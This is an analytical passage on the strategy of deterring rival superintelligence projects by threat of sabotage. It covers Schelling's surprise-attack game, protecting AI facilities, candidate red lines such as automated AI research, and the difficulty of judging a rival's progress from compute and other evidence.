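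The advice to build in remote places also has a drawback. Mueller notes that a state can make its threats of retaliation more credible by putting likely targets near civilians, since an attack there would be more likely to escalate. A data centre in the desert is safer for the public, but a rival could more easily justify attacking it.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

The argument for protection starts from a different danger, that two states may attack each other only because each expects the other to attack. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether this could happen to rational players. His version in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) opens with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot because he fears the householder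 is about to, and the householder, knowing this, has a reason to shoot first.

In Schelling's numerical example, each player gets 1 if neither attacks, 0.5 for a successful surprise attack, −0.5 for suffering one, and 0 if both attack at once. Peace is the best result for both. Schelling then supposes that each player has some known probability *P* of attacking even when it shouldn't, perhaps through irrationality or error.

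Now let the players be two states with exposed AI programmes, and assume that whoever strikes first can disable the other before it can reply. If A waits, it gets peace with probability 1 − *P* and suffers a surprise attack with probability *P*, so waiting is worth

(1 − *P*) − 0.5*P* = 1 − 1.5*P*.

If A attacks, it surprises B with probability 1 − *P*, and otherwise B's attack is already on its way, so attacking is worth 0.5(1 − *P*) to A.

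Waiting is better as long as *P* is below one half. If A thinks there is a 20% chance that B will attack without good reason, waiting is worth 0.7 and attacking 0.4, so A waits. If A puts the chance at 60%, waiting is worth 0.1 and attacking 0.2, so A attacks. B can work this out, so it attacks too, even if it had no other reason to distrust A, and both end up with 0.

The level of suspicion at which attacking becomes better than waiting depends on how much a surprise attack gains. If it gains *h* and the victim loses the same amount, waiting is better only when *P*, the probability that the other side will attack, is below 1 − *h*. If *h* is 0.9, a suspicion of just over 10% would be enough to start a war that both sides wanted to avoid.

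Schelling found that suspicion does not build up gradually in this game. When both states know both values of *P*, they both attack if either value is above the threshold. If both values are below it, A's worry about B's worry changes nothing. Suspicion builds gradually only if the players become more likely to attack as they become more frightened. Schelling adds that a group deciding by vote can behave this way, because its members have different thresholds and more of them vote to attack as the danger grows. A cabinet in a crisis might therefore be less steady than any one of its members.

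Protection raises the threshold for striking first. Suppose a first strike catches the other side unprepared only 40% of the time, and otherwise has the same result as a simultaneous attack. If *h* is 0.5, surprise is worth 0.2 on average, and waiting is better until *P* reaches 80%.

A state can even gain from its rival's protection. In the case where A put the chance of attack at 60%, suppose B protects itself so well that A cannot surprise it. Attacking is now worth nothing to A, while waiting is still worth 0.1, so A waits. B, which was never much worried about an unprovoked attack, can then wait too. Schelling compares the two sides to partners who keep separate padlocks on a shared vault, where one partner should buy the other a padlock if the other cannot afford it.

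### Two plans for resilience

In February 2026 Mazarr proposed Resilient Equilibrium, a four-part alternative to MAIM. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, and the United States would use its new AI capabilities with visible restraint. It would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI programmes so that it could follow their progress, notice systems slipping out of control and identify attackers. Finally, it would keep investing in AI to avoid falling decisively behind.

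The fourth part, which Mazarr considers the most important, is resilience. The country would hide, disperse and harden parts of its AI infrastructure, defend them actively and build in spare capacity. It would also prepare the rest of society through stronger cybersecurity, disaster recovery plans and practice running essential services when some systems have failed. With these measures in place, an attacker could never count on escaping retaliation.

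Some parts of Mazarr's plan are in tension. Mazarr wants the United States to know as much as possible about China's AI programmes, but it will know less if China also hides and disperses its infrastructure. The plan also depends on progress being gradual, as Mazarr expects, and Mazarr accepts that a single decisive threshold could change how both governments think.

Frelinger and Mueller published their AGI Rideout strategy with RAND that April. In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it before responding. They worry about an all-out race among states that believe the first to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Their strategy would make the American AI sector more resilient and develop ways to counter the AI-enabled weapons that rivals field, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. The aim is for the United States to keep its options open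 and avoid disaster whatever path AI takes.

Countermeasures complement resilience because they reduce the advantage of winning the AI race as well as the harm an attack can do. A state that expects to blunt its rival's new weapons has less to fear from coming second, and so less reason to race or to sabotage the leader. Resilience alone would not have this effect, since protecting a data centre does not defend a state against a rival that has pulled far ahead.

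*Analytical Evaluation Report (2026)*, an unsigned online review of the strategy, objects that if AI systems begin to improve themselves very quickly, each countermeasure may arrive too late, and riding out the transition would only postpone defeat. Both RAND plans are therefore best suited to a world in which a lead takes years to turn into power, but MAIM's supporters worry most about a lead that does so in months.

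Mueller points out that most protective measures give their owner little extra ability to attack, so they are less likely than retaliatory forces to create a security dilemma. This advantage does not depend on how fast AI advances. The disadvantage is that the state must commit resources and accept slower AI development in advance, whether or not an attack comes. Companies that see no danger may refuse to accept these losses, and the government has limited power over them.

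### Is an AI project more like a city or a missile?

The Cold War taught that some things should be protected and others left exposed. Schelling considered it more urgent to protect weapons than people, because the nuclear balance depended on each side's ability to strike back. He calculated that 200 bombers safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 with a 10% chance of surviving. Exposed populations serve as hostages, like those that rulers once exchanged to guarantee a promise. The ABM Treaty fits this pattern, since it originally let each country defend one field of missile silos as well as its capital.

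The case for leaving AI facilities exposed is strongest in a project's early stages, when the project is more like a city than a weapon. A state that loses its largest data centre can still use its missiles and hackers to wreck the attacker's data centres in return. A surprise attack therefore gains little, because both sides would probably lose their projects, and the reciprocal fear that Schelling described is weak.

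The comparison changes once AI systems run a country's cyber operations or help direct its defences. An attack on those systems could disarm the country, or make its leaders fear that it would, so leaving them exposed would be like parking bombers in the open. Fearon similarly thinks little can be done about such fears except to make retaliatory forces more robust. The same data centre might train a new model while running older ones that defend the country's networks, in which case a rival could not attack the training without also threatening the defences.

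The comparison with cities is imperfect even early on. Neither superpower would have gained much by destroying the other's cities, so the cities were safe while the peace lasted. Under MAIM, the rival wants to destroy the AI project because it fears the project. Leaving the project exposed therefore invites attack whenever the rival thinks it can escape serious retaliation.

The two camps disagree less about protecting things other than AI facilities. Stronger nuclear forces and a sturdier power grid would not stop a rival from sabotaging a training run, but they would reduce what an AI-equipped attacker could achieve, which is much of what Mazarr, Frelinger and Mueller want.

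### What protection does to a threat of sabotage

Suppose protection cuts the chance of successful sabotage from 60% to 20% in the earlier example, where A can race and B can only sabotage. The largest loss from retaliation that B will accept falls from 8.4 to 2.8, while the extra loss needed to deter A rises from 1.6 to 3.2.

Protection therefore makes an attack less likely and weakens deterrence. If B would lose more than 2.8 from retaliation, B does not attack A, and A races.

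Protection leaves A better off by 4 and B worse off by 14 than they would be if the threat worked and nobody raced. Their combined loss of 10 comes entirely from the 10% chance that the race ends in catastrophe. Without that risk, protection would only shift 9 from B to A. This is why people who fear superintelligence itself tend to prefer exposure. Those who worry more about a war started by mistake have reason to accept the extra racing that protection brings, and a government with a clear lead has reason to favor protection whatever it thinks of the dangers.

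Redundancy could considerably lower an attack's success rate. Schelling used missiles to show how quickly the number of strikes an attacker needs grows with the number of targets, and the same arithmetic applies to data centres. Suppose a project needs more than five working sites, and each strike has an even chance of disabling its target. To reduce the working sites to an average of five, the attacker needs about 10 strikes if there are 10 sites, about 40 if there are 20, and about 120 if there are 40.

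The calculation assumes that each strike succeeds or fails independently, but sites that run the same software or depend on the same supplier might all fail together. Mueller warns that protecting only part of an AI sector may achieve little, since an attacker can attack whatever remains weak. Spreading copies of a model across many sites would also give thieves more places to steal it from.

Protecting AI facilities against cyberattacks but not missiles creates a further danger, because rivals could be left with missiles as their only threat. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that developers might build strong cyber defences by using large numbers of AI systems to find and fix software flaws. A rival might then fire at a data centre, wrongly believing that it is training the most advanced system, particularly if the owner has started to hide its work.

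In the example, cyber defences could lead B to choose a more dangerous attack. Suppose covert sabotage and a missile strike would each succeed 60% of the time, but retaliation would reduce B's payoff by 3 after sabotage and by 8 after missiles. Either attack is worth 8.4 to B before retaliation, so sabotage would leave B 5.4 better off than doing nothing, and missiles only 0.4. B would choose sabotage. If cyber defences then cut the success rate of sabotage to 20%, sabotage would leave B 0.2 worse off than doing nothing. The missile strike would still leave B 0.4 better off, so B would choose that instead.

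B would also give up on missiles if their success rate fell below about 57%, or if it expected the harm from retaliation to exceed 8.4. Between nuclear powers, that harm could be vastly greater, so B would more likely do nothing. But a government convinced that its survival was at stake might attack anyway. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also note that even countries with strong cyber forces have rarely managed very damaging cyberattacks in wartime. Governments may therefore already face a choice between sabotage that is too weak and missiles that are too dangerous.

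### While protection is half built

A heavily protected AI facility may discourage attack once it is finished, but that gives a rival a reason to attack while it is being built. *Superintelligence Strategy* mentions that saboteurs could strike an underground data centre during the years it takes to build. Israel had a similar reason to act early in 1981, when it bombed an Iraqi reactor before it held nuclear fuel, partly because a later attack could have spread radioactive material.

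Construction matters under the same numbers. Suppose retaliation would worsen B's result by 4, and B thinks A will race with probability *r*. If A's project will stay exposed, B can wait to see whether A races and attack only if it does, which improves B's expected result by *r*(8.4 − 4) = 4.4*r*. Attacking now changes it by 8.4*r* − 4, which is less unless B is certain that A will race, so B waits.

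If A is building protection that will cut the success rate to 20%, an attack after it is finished will be worth only 2.8 before retaliation. B would not make that attack, so it gains nothing by waiting. B does better to attack during construction if *r* is above about 48%. A might be building the protection out of fear, with no plan to race, but B would lose its chance to make a worthwhile attack if it waited to find out.

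This is a reason to protect projects early, before anyone thinks a race to superintelligence is close. If B thought there was only a 10% chance that A would race, it would not attack the site where A was building a bunker. Measures that take weeks, such as backing up models and arranging spare computing capacity, also give a rival less time to act than building a bunker, which takes years.

Rivals could also agree to protect their projects at the same pace, so that neither is protected first. Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, an essay first published in 1960, argues that a country can work with its enemies to guard against surprise attack without giving up its own military policy. Such an agreement would be harder for AI than for missiles, because safer missiles mainly helped each side retaliate, while safer data centres would also help each side race to develop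 AI. The states would probably need limits on what they did inside the protected sites and a way to verify compliance. Without those, the best time to build protection is when the danger seems remote, but companies then have the least reason to pay for it.

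## Red lines: what would trigger an attack

A threat to attack an AI project deters only if the government behind the project knows what would trigger the attack. Strategists call such a threshold a red line. AI development has no step as clear as the red lines for nuclear weapons. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, and Wildeford and Delaney also consider the building of a bomb by a country outside the recognised nuclear powers a fairly clear line.

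A usable red line must meet four conditions. Both sides must be able to recognise when someone has crossed it. Crossing it must be a discrete event. It must come early enough for the side making the threat to act before the danger arrives. And that side must want to act, given the downsides of an attack. Abecassis's checklist for MIRI includes a fifth condition, that the rival must be unable to get what it wants without crossing the line. A ban on large data centres would fail this condition if many small ones could do the same work.

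Drawing a red line early leaves more time to respond, but earlier steps look more harmless, so it is harder to believe that anyone would start a war over them.

### Six candidates

"AGI" is the weakest candidate for a red line. People disagree about what the term means, so one government could deny having reached AGI while another insisted it had. Even Hendrycks and Khoja, who defend vague thresholds, call this one vacuous.

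A compute threshold would forbid training runs above a set amount of computation. Because the limit is a number, crossing it is a distinct event, and it happens before anyone can use the finished model. But a rival would need inspections to check how much computation a run used, and computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Abecassis also points out that developers can improve a model considerably after its main training, so a state could keep advancing without crossing the threshold.

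A very large data centre is easier to see. In a 2023 article in TIME, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, proposed an international moratorium whose members would be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". A treaty would set that red line. Without one, a government would be threatening war over a building that might only be serving customers. Abecassis nevertheless prefers red lines this early, drawn at advanced chip manufacturing or the concentration of computing power, because outsiders can monitor them. Such limits would delay some of the benefits of AI, and a government that demanded them would probably have to accept them too.

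A declared national project to build superintelligence would be unmistakable, and the announcement would probably come years before any superintelligence existed. But the announcement would reveal only what the government hoped to achieve. A government that feared attack could also choose not to announce the project, or let private companies do the work.

Military use of AI is too broad a category to serve as a single red line. Armies already use AI for routine work, and nobody would start a war over that. A cyberweapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal would be worth fighting over, but a state that waited until the weapon was used would act too late. *Superintelligence Strategy* lists some dangerous abilities that a state could watch for earlier, including highly sophisticated cyberattack and expert-level virology. But according to Abecassis, models improve broadly, so a developer trying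 to build a better programming assistant may end up with a model that is also better at hacking.

Hendrycks and Khoja favour drawing the line at fully automated AI research. They write that disruption would clearly be warranted if a huge fleet of AI systems were designing the next generation on their own. This line comes closest to what rivals fear, so their will to act should be strongest here, but it does much worse on the other tests.

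| Candidate | Can both sides recognise it? | Is crossing a distinct event? | Is it early enough? | Would the threatener want to act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "AGI" | No | No | Unclear | Perhaps |
| Compute threshold | Only with inspections | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| Very large data centre | Usually | Roughly | Yes | Not at present |
| Declared national project | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unlikely |
| Fully automated AI research | With difficulty | No | Disputed | Most likely |
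| Military use | Sometimes | Sometimes | Not for the worst uses | Only for the worst uses |

### Erosion by small steps

A rival can also approach a forbidden outcome in steps so small that none seems worth a war, which strategists call salami slicing. Abecassis compares this to the problem of deterring gradual encroachment in Ukraine and Taiwan, and expects it to be severe with AI because models' usefulness to researchers increases smoothly.

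Why this should work is not obvious, since a threatener that can see where the steps are leading could attack at the first one. Suppose a rival's project has 25 steps, each of which harms the threatener by 2, for a total of 50 if the project is completed. An attack would end the project for good, but retaliation would harm the threatener by 8. If the rival is certain to continue, the threatener should attack at once.

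The threatener may hope, however, that the rival will stop by itself. Waiting for one more step allows 2 units of harm but avoids the attack's 8 if the rival then stops, so waiting is better whenever the chance of that is above 25%. If the rival cuts its steps into quarters, each doing 0.5 units of harm, a chance of just over 6% is enough. A friendly summit or a new round of talks could repeatedly give the threatener that much hope. Meanwhile, each step leaves less harm for an attack to prevent, and once only four of the original steps remain, an attack prevents no more harm than it causes.

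Most of the harm from a project to build superintelligence would probably come at the end. An attack would then remain worthwhile until late in the project, but the early steps would do so little harm that the threatener would be tempted to put off its decision until it had hardly any time left to attack.

### How much automation is too much?

The automation of AI research shows how hard it would be to say when a rival had crossed such a line. Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) that its model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate uses a scale, described by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where AI works without any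 human involvement. At AL4, AI does most of the task from high-level instructions and people only supervise. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously, but it was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of it.

A rival that drew its line at AI collaborating in most research would therefore have had to attack already. A line at AI leading most research might require an attack within months if the rise since February continues. A line at full automation might never be crossed, because the developer could keep a few people in supervisory jobs.

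Percentages are also misleading because the last few points matter most. As a rough illustration, if AI does a share *f* of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, research goes 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast.

| Share of the work done by AI | Speed of research |
|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

An intelligence agency that estimated AI's share of research work at 94%, give or take five points, could not tell a ninefold acceleration from a hundredfold one. These figures simplify real research, where AI's work takes time and AI also helps people with their part, but a red line at 50% would still allow far less acceleration than one at 99%.

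The percentage also depends on what is counted. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives a far higher figure for programming than Anthropic later gave for research as a whole. It also describes an experiment in which Claude matched a human researcher's judgement about what to do next 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 51% the previous November. A government looking for a reason to attack could cite the most alarming of these figures, while the government it accuses could cite the least alarming.

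A rival would also have little reason to trust the 26% figure. According to IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI divided the work, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings.

A government could instead draw the line at a certain speedup in AI research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a threshold of this kind that Anthropic has set for itself. The company will meet it when its models are improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and automation is a plausible cause of the speedup.

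Informed people still disagreed about whether Anthropic had reached its threshold. In its August risk report, the company did not yet believe that AI had doubled the speed of its research, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). From August to October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the company's internal data, test scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. According to Globaia's summary, METR found that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from METR's report that the company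 had already crossed it.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to read it. A foreign intelligence service would usually have less evidence. The problem may also be growing, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update on public models, that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure.

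Publishing more would help only up to a point, because the details that might convince a rival government that a project had not crossed a red line could also help that government's own developers catch up. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

Companies may move their thresholds as well. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects that if a leading developer's model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the developer will change the threshold or find a way to ignore the crossing. Mowshowitz also expects a developer to act if a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. Governments might show the same good sense, but a rival that saw them excuse repeated crossings would learn to doubt their next warning.

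### Does the line have to be precise?

Hendrycks and Khoja think critics ask for too much precision. The United States has never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, yet no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. Vague words like "reasonable" also work in laws. Hendrycks and Khoja would start with deliberately vague red lines and clarify them through continuing talks. If talks failed, an early, limited act of sabotage could show the other side that it had crossed a line.

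The legal comparison is weak because courts decide what "reasonable" means and can enforce their decision, and no court could settle whether a rival's research was too automated. The power grid is a better example, but a blackout is unmistakable, whereas the point at which research becomes too automated is vague. America's ambiguity over Taiwan differs in the same way, because it concerns how the United States would respond to an invasion, and everyone would know that an invasion had begun.

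Critics fear that a vague red line would encourage a rival to test how far it could go. Wildeford and Delaney add that the United States might mistake a Chinese threat for a bluff. The rival's willingness to test the line depends on how much it would gain. Suppose the side making the threat will attack at some level of automation between 40% and 80%, and its rival considers every point in that range equally likely. The rival gains 1 from each further point and would lose 20 if attacked. At 40%, the next point brings a 1 in 40 chance of attack, an expected loss of only 0.5, so the rival continues. At 60%, the chance has risen to 1 in 20, so the expected loss equals the gain and the rival stops.

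By then, however, the rival has run an even chance of setting off an attack. A precise and credible line at 60% would have stopped it in almost the same place without that risk. But if the rival would lose more than 40 from an attack, it stays out of the range altogether, and the threatener keeps it to 40% without having promised to start a war at 41%.

Vague threats might protect a power grid but fail to restrain an AI project. A foreign government gains little by causing a blackout in peacetime, and it risks a devastating response. But a lead in AI could be worth a great deal, and the expected penalty for pursuing one may be a few months' delay.

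A vague red line can also lead to the premature attack that Rehman and colleagues feared. Poor intelligence already makes such an attack a danger in any race to superintelligence, and vagueness adds to the danger because a government that wants to avoid war cannot be sure what it must not do.

Using limited sabotage as a warning could reduce both dangers, since it would give the side making the threat an option between war and doing nothing. It would also allow small penalties for small steps, which is the natural answer to salami slicing. But a warning works only if the target knows who sent it and why. Anonymous sabotage may deter by wrecking a project, but the target government cannot tell from it which line it has crossed.

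### Weeks or months

Even a clear red line helps only if rivals have time to act after it is crossed. Abecassis argues that the latest a state could act is when automated researchers are at work. Rivals would still have time to respond then if superintelligence took months or years to follow, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, but perhaps not if it took only weeks.

The difference also affects what kind of attack a state would choose. If each measure takes a month to try and assess, a state with six months can start with covert interference and escalate only if that fails. A state with six weeks has time for one attempt, and would be tempted to use the most destructive measure available. A vague red line would be especially dangerous with so little time, because neither side could ask what the other had meant.

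Recent evidence suggests a faster run-up to full automation than many people expected. Cotra calculates that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress at Anthropic, it may have made research labour about ten times as productive, because limited computing power for experiments holds back the overall pace. Simply extrapolating these compounding gains leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the METR findings point to fully self-improving AI in less than a year, but acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit a bottleneck.

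These forecasts deal more with the period before the line is crossed than with what follows. They suggest that rivals may have several months of warning before research is fully automated, even if they have only weeks afterwards, provided they notice the signs. Progress at Anthropic picked up around October 2025, and METR published its assessment in November 2026. Spies may have known sooner, but a government that relied on public evidence would have learned of the change about a year late, which is longer than the whole period that some of these forecasts allow.

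Hendrycks and Khoja accept that full automation might be too close to superintelligence to serve as the red line. In that case, they would use inspections to enforce earlier lines with a wider margin of safety. This would bring their position closer to Abecassis's, but an earlier line is harder to defend with a threat of war.

### What governments have announced

No government appears to have announced a level of AI development that would lead it to attack. The United States has set up a high-level task force on superintelligence, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio has acknowledged that the technology poses serious risks (IANS, *US forms high-level task force to regulate AI superintelligence*, 2026). The group, called the Super Intelligence Force, has 120 days to recommend policy. *Trump’s Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense* (Wasinger and Yang, 2026) says its work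 reportedly includes how Washington should respond to AI incidents. That work could eventually produce something like a red line, but an incident usually means something has already gone wrong, and MAIM requires a line that comes earlier.

Military use of AI is the area where Washington and Beijing have come closest to agreeing on a limit. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Donald Trump said the two leaders had agreed to "joint guardrails" for AI, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that China's account of the meeting gives little further detail. As Bessent described it, the agreement limits how militaries use AI but does not restrict research.

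Days before the meeting, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI could develop goals of its own in an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. The article did not call for a slowdown, and some readers may take it as the journal's own opinion. Chinese developers talk openly about AI that improves itself. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs. A company that expected foreign sabotage for building such a model would probably say less about its plans.

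## Judging how advanced a rival's AI is

A government that has settled on a red line still has to find out whether its rival has crossed it. The government may attack a harmless project if it overestimates the rival's progress, or discover the danger too late to act if it underestimates that progress.

### What outsiders can see

The physical parts of an AI programme are hard to hide. Satellites can photograph data centres, and their cooling equipment and power lines show roughly how much electricity they use. Many chip makers also publish their sales. *Our latest work*, a list of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, puts the computing capacity of Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7% of that of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest data centre.

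Researchers can also give away secret work when they stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that a bomb project was probably under way. An AI company whose best-known researchers suddenly fell silent might attract similar suspicion.

Released models give the most direct evidence because anyone can test them, but tests soon become too easy to separate the best models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines many tests into a single scale, which allows comparisons between models that were never given the same test. The method doesn't assume that more computing power makes a better model.

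Outsiders see much less of a company's algorithms, its unreleased models and its use of AI in its own research. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic published a chart of its models' abilities that included three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Anyone judging Anthropic by its public models would have underestimated how advanced its AI was.

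Hardware counts are also incomplete evidence. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI companies together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power, so knowing a country's total number of chips is not enough to tell how much frontier research it does. Counts also miss some chips. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia.

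Even evidence from inside a company can support different conclusions. METR attributes 80% of the speed-up at Anthropic to AI, but Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below 50%. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers became more productive would also give them more computing power for experiments. A rival government would care which is right, because if AI is causing most of the speed-up, progress could soon accelerate out of control, but if computing power matters more, restricting the supply of chips might still slow it.

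### What computing power reveals

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the most common proxy for its capability. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on the makers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and a 2025 American framework set a threshold of 10²⁶.

Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates had typically been too high. For example, Vladimir Nesov, writing on the forum LessWrong, had estimated about 3 × 10²⁶ operations for one group of Claude models, based partly on Anthropic's likely profit margins. After the disclosure, he roughly halved his estimate of the hardware needed to train them.

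Total spending is also a poor guide to how advanced a rival's AI is. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. By a rough calculation, chips that each do 400 trillion useful operations a second and rent for $2 an hour could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations for about $140 million, or 1.4% of that quarter's bill. Most of the money goes to other things, such as serving customers and running experiments, so an outsider who knew only the total could not tell how large any one training run was.

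Better algorithms explain much of the gap between computing power and ability. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish thinks many recent gains came from algorithms, and that progress could speed up further as AI takes over algorithm research, even if training runs grow little. Caputo (2025) pointed out in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that developers were also increasingly improving results by letting models reason for longer when they answer, which the size of the training run does not capture.

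A fixed threshold can therefore miss efficient models, as 10²⁶ operations missed most of the year's Claude models, and it catches more ordinary ones as computing gets cheaper. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. Anthropic now recommends this lower threshold to regulators, which would miss fewer efficient models but catch more ordinary ones. This is reasonable for regulation, where *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) treats compute as a first filter that leads to closer scrutiny, because a needless safety review wastes some time and money. The same error is more dangerous when a developer or state is deciding whether to attack a rival, since a needless attack could start a war.

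Another possible measure is pretraining loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that companies use it to set common limits on their progress. Kaplan objects that loss leaves out the later stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each company also measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. Even a company that stole its rival's loss figures could not tell from them which of the two was ahead.

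The disclosure about Claude also matters for secret projects. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) called it very bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters of chips, because smaller clusters may now be enough. With the same assumptions as before, about 29,000 chips could complete 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. At $40,000 each, $3 billion would buy 75,000 chips, more than twice as many as needed.

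Nesov replied that the answer depends on how much computation the dangerous abilities require. The disclosure covers most of the year's Claude models but not necessarily the strongest, which may have used considerably more than 10²⁶ operations. Nesov guesses that even with this year's better algorithms, matching the first version of Fable would take about 10²⁶ operations, and matching later versions more. If so, monitoring chips would still help, but inspectors would have to look for smaller sites, and the limit would need to fall each time algorithms improved.

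### Four problems with mutual observation

MAIM depends on rivals being able to follow each other's progress. In the August 2025 AI Frontiers critique, Arnold argues that they would often fail, for four reasons.

Observers may watch the wrong things. *Superintelligence Strategy* emphasizes chips, computing power and data centres, but new algorithms, new model designs and ways of learning from less data may matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which did well against American rivals despite costing much less to develop. According to a report Arnold quotes, senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations said R1 had surprised them.

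Outsiders assumed that two strong models, DeepSeek and Claude, needed more resources than they did. An intelligence agency that makes the same mistake will tend to underestimate rivals with few chips, which for the United States would mean underestimating China.

A rival's AI may also advance too quickly for others to judge. Arnold has in mind a takeoff lasting days or even hours, much faster than Hendrycks and Khoja expect. In such a takeoff, a company could make a breakthrough and use it, or lose control of it, before rivals clearly understood what had happened.

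Development is also spread across many organizations. Arnold counts at least a dozen American companies working on frontier models, some at several sites, and more in Europe. China may find it easier to judge its rivals' progress because Western companies have poor security, while Chinese companies are harder to infiltrate and must help their government when it asks. But Chinese companies often publish their models for anyone to download and study, which gives the United States some of the information it would otherwise have to steal.

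Finally, spying can cause a crisis. During the Cold War, the superpowers tolerated some spying, but some botched missions nearly led to escalation. With AI, a government that spies to learn how advanced its rival is can also obtain the rival's methods. The rival may respond by tightening secrecy or by spreading false information that makes its progress look slower than it is.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence would suffer from poor information. This argument is stronger for missed threats than for false alarms. A government that discovered a real threat too late would be at least as helpless without a plan for sabotage as with one. But in an ordinary race, a government that wrongly thinks its rival is about to win may speed up its own research or tighten its export controls, whereas under MAIM it may attack.

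### How much evidence would justify an attack?

Suppose a government thinks there is a 2% chance that its rival is secretly making a bid for dominance. The government watches for a warning sign, such as many top researchers being moved to a closed site. The sign appears in 90% of cases where there is a bid and in 10% of cases where there isn't.

Of 1,000 such situations, 20 involve a real bid, and the sign appears in 18 of those. It also appears in 98 of the 980 without one. Although the sign is quite reliable, only 18 of the 116 alarms are real, or about 15%, because real bids are so rare.

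If the government also sees a second sign that is equally reliable and independent of the first, the chance of a real bid rises to 62%, because both signs appear in about 16 of the real cases and 10 of the false ones.

Whether to attack depends on how bad each mistake would be. Let missing a real bid be five times as bad as a needless attack, and assume that a justified attack works and does the attacker no harm. If *p* is the probability of a real bid, attacking is better when

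5*p* > 1 − *p*,

which means when *p* is above one sixth, or about 17%. One sign is then not quite enough and two signs are. A government that followed this rule correctly would still be wrong in 38% of its attacks.

The assumption about a justified attack is optimistic. If retaliation makes a justified attack as damaging as a needless one, the threshold rises to 20%. If the attack also has only a 60% chance of working, the threshold rises to 33%.

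The decision also depends heavily on the government's starting estimate. One sign would have been enough to cross the 17% threshold if the government had started at 2.2% instead of 2%. No intelligence agency can estimate the chance of an unprecedented event that precisely, so two careful analysts could see the same evidence and give opposite advice.

Very high stakes can make the evidence almost irrelevant. Arnold describes the harm from missing a real threat as existential. If a government considers that harm 50 times as bad as a needless attack, the threshold for attacking falls to just under 2%, and the government should attack without having seen any sign of a threat. Higher estimates of the harm from retaliation would raise the threshold, which is one reason nuclear weapons might still restrain a frightened government.

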